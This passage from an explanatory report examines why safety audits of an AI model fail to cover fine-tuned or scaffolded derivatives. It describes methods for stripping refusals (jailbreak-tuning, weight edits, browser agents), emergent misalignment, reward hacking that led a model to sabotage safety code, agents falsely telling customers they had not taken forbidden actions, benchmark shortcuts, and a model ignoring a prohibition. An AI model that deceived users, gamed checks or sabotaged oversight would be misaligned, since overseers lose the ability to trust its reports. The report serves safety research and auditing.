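| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5, medium reasoning | The same | 12% to 46% |
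| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent to the developer's own scaffold | 58.6% to 72–75% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | A standard scaffold to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | Before and after automated revision of the scaffold | 69.7% to 77.0% |

The Mini results come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues run at Princeton. In their 2025 paper, task-specific scaffolds beat the general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on Mini and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)* lists 44.4% on CORE-Bench Hard with the task-specific scaffold and 28.9% with the general-purpose one. Its *Claude Code* page lists 62.2% on the same test for Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's own coding scaffold, without the high reasoning setting.

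Different teams built these scaffolds with different budgets, so the public results can't show which component caused the differences in scores. Some low scores may also reflect faulty software. Kapoor and colleagues found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. High scores can also be misleading, since in eight cases an agent with web access found the benchmark's answers online.

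Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with three models, three scaffolds and 100 software tasks. The simplest scaffold had no way to recover from errors. The second compressed the history and retried failed tool calls, and the most elaborate also checked every step and could return to an earlier state. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. GPT-5.4 scored highest with the simplest scaffold, Kimi K2.6 with the second and GLM-5.1 with the most elaborate.

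The paper concludes that the scaffold often matters more than the model in long tasks, provided the models are of similar ability. The team deliberately chose models with nearly equal scores and made one scaffold very bare, so the experiment was likely to show a larger effect for scaffolds than for models. Chance could also explain some of the changes in ranking, since the models were only a few points apart on 100 tasks. Still, the experiment shows that a well-built scaffold can add around ten points to a capable model's score, which is more than enough to push the model past a risk limit.

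### Whether stronger models gain less

Hu and colleagues found that scaffolds mattered less for a newer model in repairing reported software faults, perhaps because a better model needs less help. On SWE-bench Verified, the elaborate scaffold OpenHands beat the minimal mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. OpenHands raised the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one, so the decline isn't just a result of the newer model having less room to improve.

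In tests on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the elaborate scaffold OpenCode added 6 points to the score of the weakest of five Qwen models and 2.7 points to that of the strongest. Among DeepSeek's models, the gain was small for the weakest, larger for the middle ones, and small again for the strongest, which scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% without it.

According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% of that benchmark by September 2026 using the simple scaffold mini-SWE-agent. A more elaborate scaffold could raise that score by at most about 3 percentage points.

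The pattern reversed on more open-ended work. On ProgramBench and on GitTaskBench, where the agent must work out how to use an existing code repository, the weaker models gained little or nothing from OpenCode, and only the stronger ones benefited consistently. Claude Code raised the two strongest models' ProgramBench scores by 9.5 and 7.6 points. Starace had also predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder GAIA questions Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most.

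This is probably because an elaborate scaffold makes up for a weak model's mistakes on familiar tasks, but a model needs some skill to use one on unfamiliar tasks. The unfamiliar tasks matter more to an auditor because a serious attack on a company network is more like them than like a routine repair. An upstream developer cannot assume that other people's scaffolds will add less to its next model.

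### Where scaffolds made little difference

The gaps so far are in what agents can do. Studies of how agents behave have found smaller and less consistent effects.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents data-analysis tasks containing a shortcut that raises the visible score but fails on hidden data. The agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. To test whether the scaffold was responsible, the team moved two models from their makers' own scaffolds to OpenCode. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%, but neither change was statistically significant. With two models and about 100 matched runs for each, the test could have missed a modest effect, though it would very likely have detected a 30-point one.

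Huyut's bank study is larger, testing four models in five scaffolds on 156 customer cases, for a total of 3,120 episodes. The agents had to follow rules based on EU law without refusing permitted requests. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged from 87.3% to 92.1% depending on the scaffold. One Qwen model ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%, enough to move it from last place among the four models to first. One DeepSeek model varied by only 1.9 points, with no detectable scaffold effect. The scaffold's effect was statistically significant in two of the four models, and the test of whether it differs between models was inconclusive (p = 0.07).

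Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 responses from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. A scaffold that splits a question into parts lowered the score by 7.3 points, largely because most of the parts no longer included the multiple-choice options.

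Large effects in opposite directions can average out in these figures. On the flattery test, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The tests also use questions that a model can answer without tools, so the small average is weak evidence about tasks that require a terminal.

The studies don't support a general figure for what a scaffold adds, because the effect depends on the model, the task and whether the score measures skill or conduct. An auditor can't add a fixed amount, such as ten points, to a developer's result to allow for scaffolding, or assume that a safe result in one scaffold will hold in another. Starace suggests the easy precaution of rerunning the test with at least one other scaffold. If the score changes a lot, the original result was specific to one combination of model and scaffold.

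### What a model can look up

Search causes a particular problem for audits of what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a possible safeguard for open-weight models. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the missing material and about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects.

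The team then wrote a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The model saw only the question in the closed-book version, while the open-book version also included the abstract, which contained the answer. Although the filtered models had never learned the facts, they performed well on the open-book version because they could still read a passage and use it.

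The team also tried circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. It made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned a model on the missing subject and gave it the source text.

The team designed the open-book questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The test measured reading comprehension, not the ability to carry out laboratory work. The paper also notes that a person with a search tool could look up the same passage, so the model might add little. The model would add more if the task required finding and combining many scattered sources, which this test didn't measure.

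Even so, the result limits what a knowledge audit can establish. A closed-book score is evidence about what the weights contain, but a customer with a search tool needs to know whether the system can find the missing facts and use them correctly, which a low score can't rule out. The auditor should also run an open-book version, with the relevant documents in the prompt, and then one where the agent has to find them. If the agent passes the open-book version but fails when it has to find the documents, its apparent safety depends on a search tool that someone else can improve.

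### Changes that leave no trace in the weights

An auditor can identify a file of weights by computing a checksum, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. This doesn't work for a scaffold, because a scaffold has no fixed boundary. The testing business might connect its agent to a database of exploits, and the checksum of the weights would stay the same. The company that runs the database could also add material without the testing business changing anything.

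Some agents change their own tools. Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2025, revises its scaffold while it works on a task, so an audit of its starting configuration does not cover the changes it makes later.

Customers using a closed model may not control the weights either. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without notice while keeping its name, and that services reselling access could supply differently quantized versions. One change to OpenAI's API broke several of the team's scaffolds, so the same agent could score lower after the change even if the model was just as capable.

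Zhang and colleagues propose that every published agent score come with a "Harness Card" that lists the tools, prompt and memory rules, step limits, checks and permissions. This would let someone else repeat the test, but the card would go out of date whenever the developer added a tool. An audit report for an agent therefore needs a date, an exact configuration and a list of changes that would require a new test, such as a new terminal or search connection.

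The auditor should also keep logs of what the agent did. In 26% of the rule violations in Huyut's study, the agent told the customer it had not taken the forbidden action, so the conversation alone would have looked like a correct refusal. The 26% figure is exploratory, but the tool log clearly showed the forbidden actions. When a company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, that log exists only if the company keeps it.

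## How modifications weaken safeguards, on purpose or by accident

The company in the invented case judged its model low-risk because the model solved few practice break-ins and refused nearly every plainly criminal request. Further training and added tools can make the model better at break-ins. Modification can also make it refuse fewer criminal requests, which helps someone planning a crime as much as a gain in skill would.

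Suppose a model refuses a share r of harmful requests and succeeds at a share q of those it attempts. A harmful request then succeeds with probability (1 − r)q. With r at 95% and q at 30%, this is 1.5%. If a modification lowers r to 5% without adding any capability, the probability rises to 28.5%, 19 times as high.

### Deliberate removal

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without external filters and monitors. Refusal behavior is trained into the weights, so the download includes it.

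According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Axios reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. The delay gave Z.ai time to improve the trained refusals, but anyone who later ran the weights on their own computer could leave out the screening system.

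People remove trained refusals by training the model further or by editing its weights. Neither method requires teaching the model dangerous facts, so removal takes few resources and leaves most of the model's skills intact. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended on one pattern of internal activity. This helps explain why people can remove refusal without doing much other damage.

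Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, and that researchers have found some tuned for malicious tasks. Many of the others have ordinary uses. For example, the Hugging Face staff had a good reason to want a model that didn't refuse when they could not get closed models to analyse captured attack code.

Closed models are also vulnerable if customers can fine-tune them. In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues used the fine-tuning services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to produce versions of the companies' models that complied fully with requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. The providers moderated the training data, but this did not prevent the attacks. Earlier attacks had often left the model less capable, but these versions still gave detailed, high-quality answers.

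### Accidental loss

A downstream developer can also weaken refusals without meaning to. The classic demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, gave them 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

In a deliberate attack, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. For Llama-2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50%.

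The team then used Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers that developers commonly used to make models more helpful. Harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Both models still refused most of the requests, so their safeguards weakened much less than in the attacks. But a developer who had trained only on harmless data, such as customer service examples, would have had no reason to check whether the model still refused requests about weapons.

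These models are old, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones, but later studies have repeatedly found the same effect. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The Effect of Fine-Tuning on Language Model Toxicity*, ran three experiments on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi models. They first confirmed that the developers' instruction training had made the models less likely to produce toxic text. They then fine-tuned these instruction-trained versions with LoRA on harmless instructions, and a small amount of this training significantly changed the toxicity rates. Finally, they tested versions that other people had fine-tuned and shared, and found that toxicity differed from the originals in ways that were hard to predict.

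The third experiment is the closest to an auditor's problem, because the testers did not make the modifications themselves. However, it measured toxic language, and a model that produces more of it will not necessarily help someone write an exploit.

Checking the training data for harmful content is not enough to predict how much fine-tuning will weaken a model's safeguards. In *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson looked for harmless examples that affect a model in a similar way to harmful ones. After fine-tuning on 100 such examples, a Llama-2 model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples from the same collection. A human reviewer would have approved all of the damaging examples, many of which were lists, bullet points or maths questions.

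Fine-tuning may weaken safeguards partly because safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly at the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared chat models with their versions from before safety training. The two differed most in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens, where a refusal usually begins. If the answer got past those tokens without a refusal, the safety-trained model tended to continue much as the earlier version would. Fine-tuning also changed the probabilities of the first few tokens the most. Training on most instruction datasets, which answer every question directly, therefore shifts the behaviour that refusal depends on.

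Developers can reduce the damage by mixing examples of refusals into their data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that this helped but did not fully restore the original level of safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety scores varied surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A developer who repeats a training run with slightly different settings should therefore also repeat the refusal test.

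Scaffolds can weaken refusals without any training. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that control a web browser on 100 harmful tasks. Models that refused a request in a chat window often carried it out as agents. When people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. Developers had mostly trained the models to refuse in conversations, which look very different from a page of browser controls. The testing business in the invented case could have lost some of the model's refusals just by connecting the model to a browser.

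### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

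This misalignment differs from losing refusals. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests. That version complied far more often than the version trained on insecure code, but it gave few misaligned answers to the open questions. An auditor who tested only refusals could therefore pass a model that gives dangerous advice to people who asked for something else.

Two control experiments suggest a cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user's request said it was for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the effect depended on what kind of assistant would respond to the request that way. An assistant that secretly plants flaws in a trusting user's program is malicious or careless, and training seems to have made the model more like that assistant in general.

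In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI separated GPT-4o's internal activity into features and found one linked to this misalignment. The feature was most active on text from morally questionable characters, and it became stronger in the misaligned versions of the model. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that the feature contributes to misalignment. The team also restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples.

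It is less clear why training produces the broad change instead of a narrow habit. In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give bad medical advice and behave normally otherwise, but only by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly in general, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights and was more stable. This explains why the broad change is easier to learn, but not why pre-training organises a model's knowledge in a way that makes it easier.

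Training can weaken safeguards even when nobody deliberately supplies bad examples, because a model can learn to fool its checker during reinforcement learning, which is a kind of dishonesty. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding exercises where it could use them. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in unrelated tests, and in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage code for a safety research project. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises removed 75% to 90% of the wider misalignment, even though it kept cheating. As with the security class, the stated context changed what the model learned from the same behaviour.

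The security firm's several thousand exploit examples might therefore carry a fairly low risk of this kind, provided the prompts present the work as authorised testing. A developer who collected the same exploits without any context would be taking a larger risk. Neither can be sure of the result, since these experiments cover few models and training sets.

### Safeguard tests of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 had little protection for modifications to weaken. In a September 2026 analysis for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models.

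At those rates, removing the refusals altogether would not change much. If an attacker already gets past them 64% of the time, removing them can multiply the chance of compliance by at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6. The official release already carries almost all of the risk, so an audit of an "uncensored" copy would add little information about which requests the model complies with.

The model has considerable skill at the tasks it refuses. *GLM-5.3*, a post on the blog of the web host Donweb, reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected defenders in April. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates are 12% and 14%, a gap that chance could easily explain.

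Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it gains if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous. The comparison also favours closed models, because trained refusals are the only safeguard a downloadable model has. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities can also help defenders.

Other testers have reached compatible results. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September, and Fasano and colleagues quote its description of GLM-5.3 as "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model.

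The security company Irregular tested the official release of GLM-5.3 in 13 simulated attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The attacks were based on real incidents and required the model to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services and coordinated its work across several machines.

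Zero refusals out of 13 does not prove that the model would accept an openly criminal request. Z.ai says it designed the safeguards to permit authorised security testing, and these attacks took place in simulated networks. But a real attacker can also claim to be authorised, and nobody can check that claim once the model is on the attacker's own machine.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers explicitly prohibited it, and used the code to reach the right answer. A downstream developer who removes or loses the trained safeguards therefore can't rely on an instruction in the prompt to replace them.

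### Whether serious attacks followed

Although the model is capable and its safeguards are weak, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that there was little public evidence that much had changed more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. He also proposed that even an accidental release of Claude Mythos in April would have accelerated existing attacks rather than caused a step change in risk. In his view, people who warned of crippled infrastructure had made a falsifiable prediction and were likely to be wrong.

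Critical vulnerabilities in GitLab and other products were disclosed in a wave later that month, alongside a rise in reported hacks that some people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it, but admitted to being "nervous" and not a cyber expert. The earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" now seemed to need qualifying, since software companies faced an expensive and turbulent change in how they work.

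Lambert's best argument is that a vulnerability is only one part of an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. That is a serious exploit, but a criminal would still have to put such a site online and get victims to visit it. Each of these steps gives defenders another chance to intervene.

The early lack of evidence was always weak support, though. One month is a short time for an attacker to plan and carry out an attack and for the victim to discover and publish it. Investigators who find an intrusion may not be able to tell which model the attacker used, and Z.ai has no logs from downloaded copies. The events of October are also hard to attribute. A rise in disclosures doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was the cause, and defenders with closed models could have found many of the flaws.

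### Removing dangerous material before training

Because anyone can strip out a model's refusals, some researchers have tried to build models that lack dangerous knowledge. In the best-known test of this idea, O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the data before training, then attacked the resulting models by fine-tuning them on such text. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after pre-training.

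An attack that trains on 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps, or updates of the weights, uses 30,000 tokens per step. It costs less than the number of steps suggests. By the 6NT estimate, training a model with 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single modern processor doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in under nine hours, which costs about $26 at a rental price of $3 an hour. Obtaining 300 million tokens of relevant text and knowing what to do with them is a larger obstacle. Filtering therefore stops a casual attacker better than a well-informed one, and a search tool can supply some of the missing facts without any training.

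Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering can build a durable safeguard when it removes the data for a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes data related to simple tendencies, such as toxicity, or very narrow scientific topics. This makes sense, because a few examples can teach a model to be rude but can't teach it virology. Results vary even within biology, and one implementation of filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. The reasons are hard to find because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used.

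Filtering training data has other drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of the model's training compute on filtering, but the filter also discarded many harmless documents. A filter has to work in every language in the training data. A developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether a model could work out a dangerous skill from harmless material that passed the filter.

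Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is an especially poor approach to hacking risks, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that knew nothing about exploits would be worse at finding and repairing flaws. Z.ai instead deliberately added training on vulnerabilities.

### Training a model to resist modification

Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a model that may already have dangerous knowledge. In one common form, the developer's software makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker might, and measures how much harmful ability returns. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack recovers less. Written as a formula, training looks for weights W that minimise

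L(W) + λ · E[H(A(W))]

where L(W) is the model's error on ordinary tasks, A(W) is the model after a simulated attack, H is the harmful ability of the result, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much ordinary performance to give up for resistance.

The average covers only the attacks the developer simulated, but a real attacker can choose different data, a different learning rate or a longer run. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested two published defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training data differently, could defeat them.

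This helps explain why reported results differ so much. Developers of tamper-resistant methods have claimed that their models withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but outside testers have undone the protection within several hundred, according to Casper and colleagues. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) needed at most 16 steps to reverse leading methods for "unlearning", a related approach that tries to erase knowledge from a trained model.

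Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. A developer who reports that a safeguard survived 5,000 steps of fine-tuning should therefore also report the attack's data, settings and cost, and someone else should choose the next attack.

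## Why an audit of the original model does not cover its derivatives

An audit finding applies to the specific weights, scaffold and safeguards tested, and to the elicitation methods available at the time. In the hypothetical case, the security firm changed the weights, which may also have changed what the model refuses. The testing business changed the scaffold, and someone else may later find better prompts. Any of these changes could raise the score, and the company that released the model did not measure their effects.

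### The gap as a formula

Let x stand for a complete configuration: the weights, the scaffold, the safeguards and the methods of elicitation. Let S(x) be the share of the audit's exercises that this configuration can solve. The company measured S(x₀), where x₀ is the release as tested. Now let A(B) be the set of all configurations that someone could build from the release for a total cost of at most B, counting computing power, data and staff time. The number that matters for a release decision is

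C(B) = max S(x), over all x in A(B)

Leaving the model unmodified uses none of the budget, so x₀ belongs to A(B) for any B, and S(x₀) ≤ C(B). A test of the unmodified model therefore gives only a lower bound on what people can do with it. The measured score can still be too high by luck or because the model has memorised solutions. More careful testing of x₀ corrects those errors, but it doesn't show how far C(B) lies above S(x₀).

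C(B) stays the same or rises as the budget grows. It also tends to rise over time for a fixed budget, because methods become more efficient. An audit finding can therefore become outdated even if nobody changes the weights. A(B) is smaller for a customer with only API access than for someone who has downloaded the model. The API customer can change the prompts and the scaffold, and can fine-tune the model if the provider offers that service, but can't edit the weights freely.

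*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets a similar standard for deleting a skill from a model. The highest score across all attacks within a budget and all test question formats must stay below a threshold, including at the numerical precision at which people will run the model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it performs as released. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, so at least one leading open-weight developer accepts the principle.

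Strictly, simulated attacks on the weights give a better lower bound on the worst case, not the "tighter upper bounds" described in the framework. A tester can try only some of the modifications in A(B), and an untried one may work better.

Tse and colleagues also sort the people who might modify a model into four groups, which correspond roughly to rising values of B. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers have a single server and public fine-tuning software. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and engineer agents, and the best-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. But once a professional team has uploaded a version without safeguards, an ordinary user can download it, so the relevant budget is that of the most capable team willing to share its work.

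### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The company's limit for open release was 20 of the 40 exercises.

| Configuration | Exercises solved, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Original model, no tools | 3 |
| Original model in the testing business's scaffold | 8 |
| Fine-tuned model, no tools | 12 |
| Fine-tuned model in the scaffold | 24 |

The original model solves 3 exercises. The scaffold alone adds 5 and the training alone adds 9. Adding both gains to the original score gives 17, which is safely under the limit, but the agent with both changes actually solves 24.

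The sum is wrong because the exercises have different requirements. Of the 21 exercises the agent gained, 7 needed only the training, 3 needed only the terminal, 2 needed either one, and 9 needed both, because the model had to know the technique and run its exploit to correct the mistakes. The sum of 17 counts the 2 that needed either one twice and leaves out the 9 that needed both.

An auditor who tested the two changes separately would notice the 2 exercises that appear in both lists of solved exercises, but would miss the 9 that the model failed in every run. The separate tests show that the model can solve 15 different exercises, but the auditor can only learn the combined score by testing both changes together. If neither change makes the model worse at anything, that score could be anywhere from 15 to 40. If the changes interfere with each other, it could be lower than 15.

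*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a real benchmark. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and removes advantages one at a time, including reasoning, tools, a good scaffold and the newer model itself. After nine steps, 9.9% remains. The paper multiplies together the fractions of the score that survive each step, so nine steps that each preserve 90% would leave only 39%. Similarly, nine improvements of 11% each would multiply a score by about 2.6.

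Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and each of those also switches to a different model, so the individual figures are rough. The pair also acknowledge that the steps are not really independent. In another of their diagrams, the lowest of several ceilings limits the score. If a poor scaffold is holding a model back, further training may add nothing until someone improves the scaffold. An auditor who tested the training alone would record no gain and might wrongly call the training harmless.

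### How far published tests lag

Gringras and Salahshoor used that example to introduce a much larger audit of the academic literature on what language models can do in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They searched 112,303 records, identified 18,574 papers that tested a named model, and obtained the full text of 4,766. They used a language model to extract the details and checked its output against a sample they had coded by hand.

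Across the 12,668 papers where the comparison was possible, the best model tested trailed the best one publicly available at the time by a median of 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

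The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Only 18.4% of the full texts give the date of the test, so for most papers the pair assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If they assume a full year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap is 3.52 points.

For derivatives, undisclosed test settings are a bigger problem than the age of the models tested. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts (1.2%) disclose every setting that applied to the model tested. Of the papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% record whether the model had any, and of those on models with a reasoning mode, 21% record whether it was on. Readers usually can't find out which scaffold the testers used, so they can't tell whether a finding would hold under a different one.

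The pair did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change with a better model or better elicitation. Papers with negative conclusions about AI did not trail significantly further behind than papers with positive ones. These are also academic studies, while a developer's release audit covers the developer's own new model. The 10-point gap is therefore a reason for caution when using published test results to judge a modified model, not an estimate of what release audits miss.

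### Who can see what

An auditor with full information about the original model, the modification and how people use the result could close much of the gap, but that information is usually split among several parties.

| Information | Upstream developer | Downstream developer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the base model was trained | Yes | Only what the upstream developer publishes | Only what the upstream developer publishes or shares |
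| Data and method of the modification | Only if the work runs on its own fine-tuning service, or the maker publishes them | Yes for its own change, often not for earlier ones | Only if the downstream developer shares them |
| Weights of the derivative | If it hosts them, or the maker publishes them | Yes, unless a provider hosts them | If someone publishes or shares them; otherwise API access at best |
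| Scaffold and tools | Partly, from API traffic; not for downloaded copies | Yes for its own, not for what customers add | Only by agreement |
| Use after release | Only for copies it runs itself | Only for copies it runs, or if customers share logs | Rarely |

Even the customer who orders a modification may be unable to inspect it. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, describe a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model but gets only API access to the result. The company can't watch the training, so it has to trust that the contractor started from the agreed base model and that later updates come from the same lineage.

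Public documentation fills few of these gaps. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models on Hugging Face had a model card, the page where a developer describes a model. The median card was about 238 words long.

### Long chains and no recall

The gap between the audited model and its derivatives widens with each round of modification. In the Granite family that Laufer and colleagues traced, 88% of the known derivatives are at least two modifications removed from IBM's original release.

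Spending also adds up when developers build on each other's versions of a model. If three developers in a row each spend $5,000 improving it, the last version has had $15,000 of work. A worst-case test with a budget of $10,000 doesn't cover that version, even though each developer spent well below $10,000.

These chains often cross borders, according to Casper and colleagues. Each extra link gives another person the chance to introduce harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor that only a particular input triggers, and makes it harder to establish who is accountable. Perplexity Deep Research, an American research tool included in the comparisons in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), is a likely example of a cross-border product. Public statements implied that it was R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with web browsing added through a scaffold or fine-tuning.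 An auditor might need information from companies in both countries.

Developers can't recall downloaded weights, so they can't undo a release if a later test shows that the first audit missed something. They can publish a repaired version, but Tse and colleagues point out that a derivative gets the repair only if its developer adopts it. The framework therefore recommends a wider safety margin for open-weight models. A measured capability level that would be acceptable in a closed model may be too high for an open release.

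### Whether cheap gains are still available

Developers now put so much effort into post-training and scaffolds that outsiders may have little left to add. In the notation above, C(B) may be close to S(x₀) for any budget an outsider is likely to have. This is plausible on some tasks, such as SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Opus 5 has almost no room left to improve. The largest models are also expensive to run and harder to fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from malicious fine-tuning at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

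But a high score on familiar tasks doesn't show that a model has reached its limit on harder ones. On the harder questions in Starace's study, the strongest Anthropic model gained more from a better scaffold than the weaker ones did. The step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 also shows that post-training can still add a lot to a strong model, at least for a developer with Z.ai's resources.

The objection is weakest on refusals. Removing them is cheap no matter how well the developer trained the model's skills, and a more skilled model can help more with harmful tasks once they are gone. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

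A small gain can also matter if the original model is near the limit. If the limit is 20 of the 40 exercises, a model that solves 18 needs only 2 more to reach it. The objection is therefore a reason to measure the remaining room for gains for each model and each danger, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss before release, rather than assume there is none.

### What derivatives inherit

An audit of the original model is still useful for assessing its derivatives, because fine-tuning starts from the original's weights and preserves much of the model. Ogawa and colleagues cite experiments with adversarial prompts, which are inputs optimised to make a model misbehave. Prompts developed on a pre-trained model worked better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts developed on unrelated models. An auditor who finds such a weakness in a popular base model has probably found one in thousands of derivatives,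 and can warn their developers without testing each one first.

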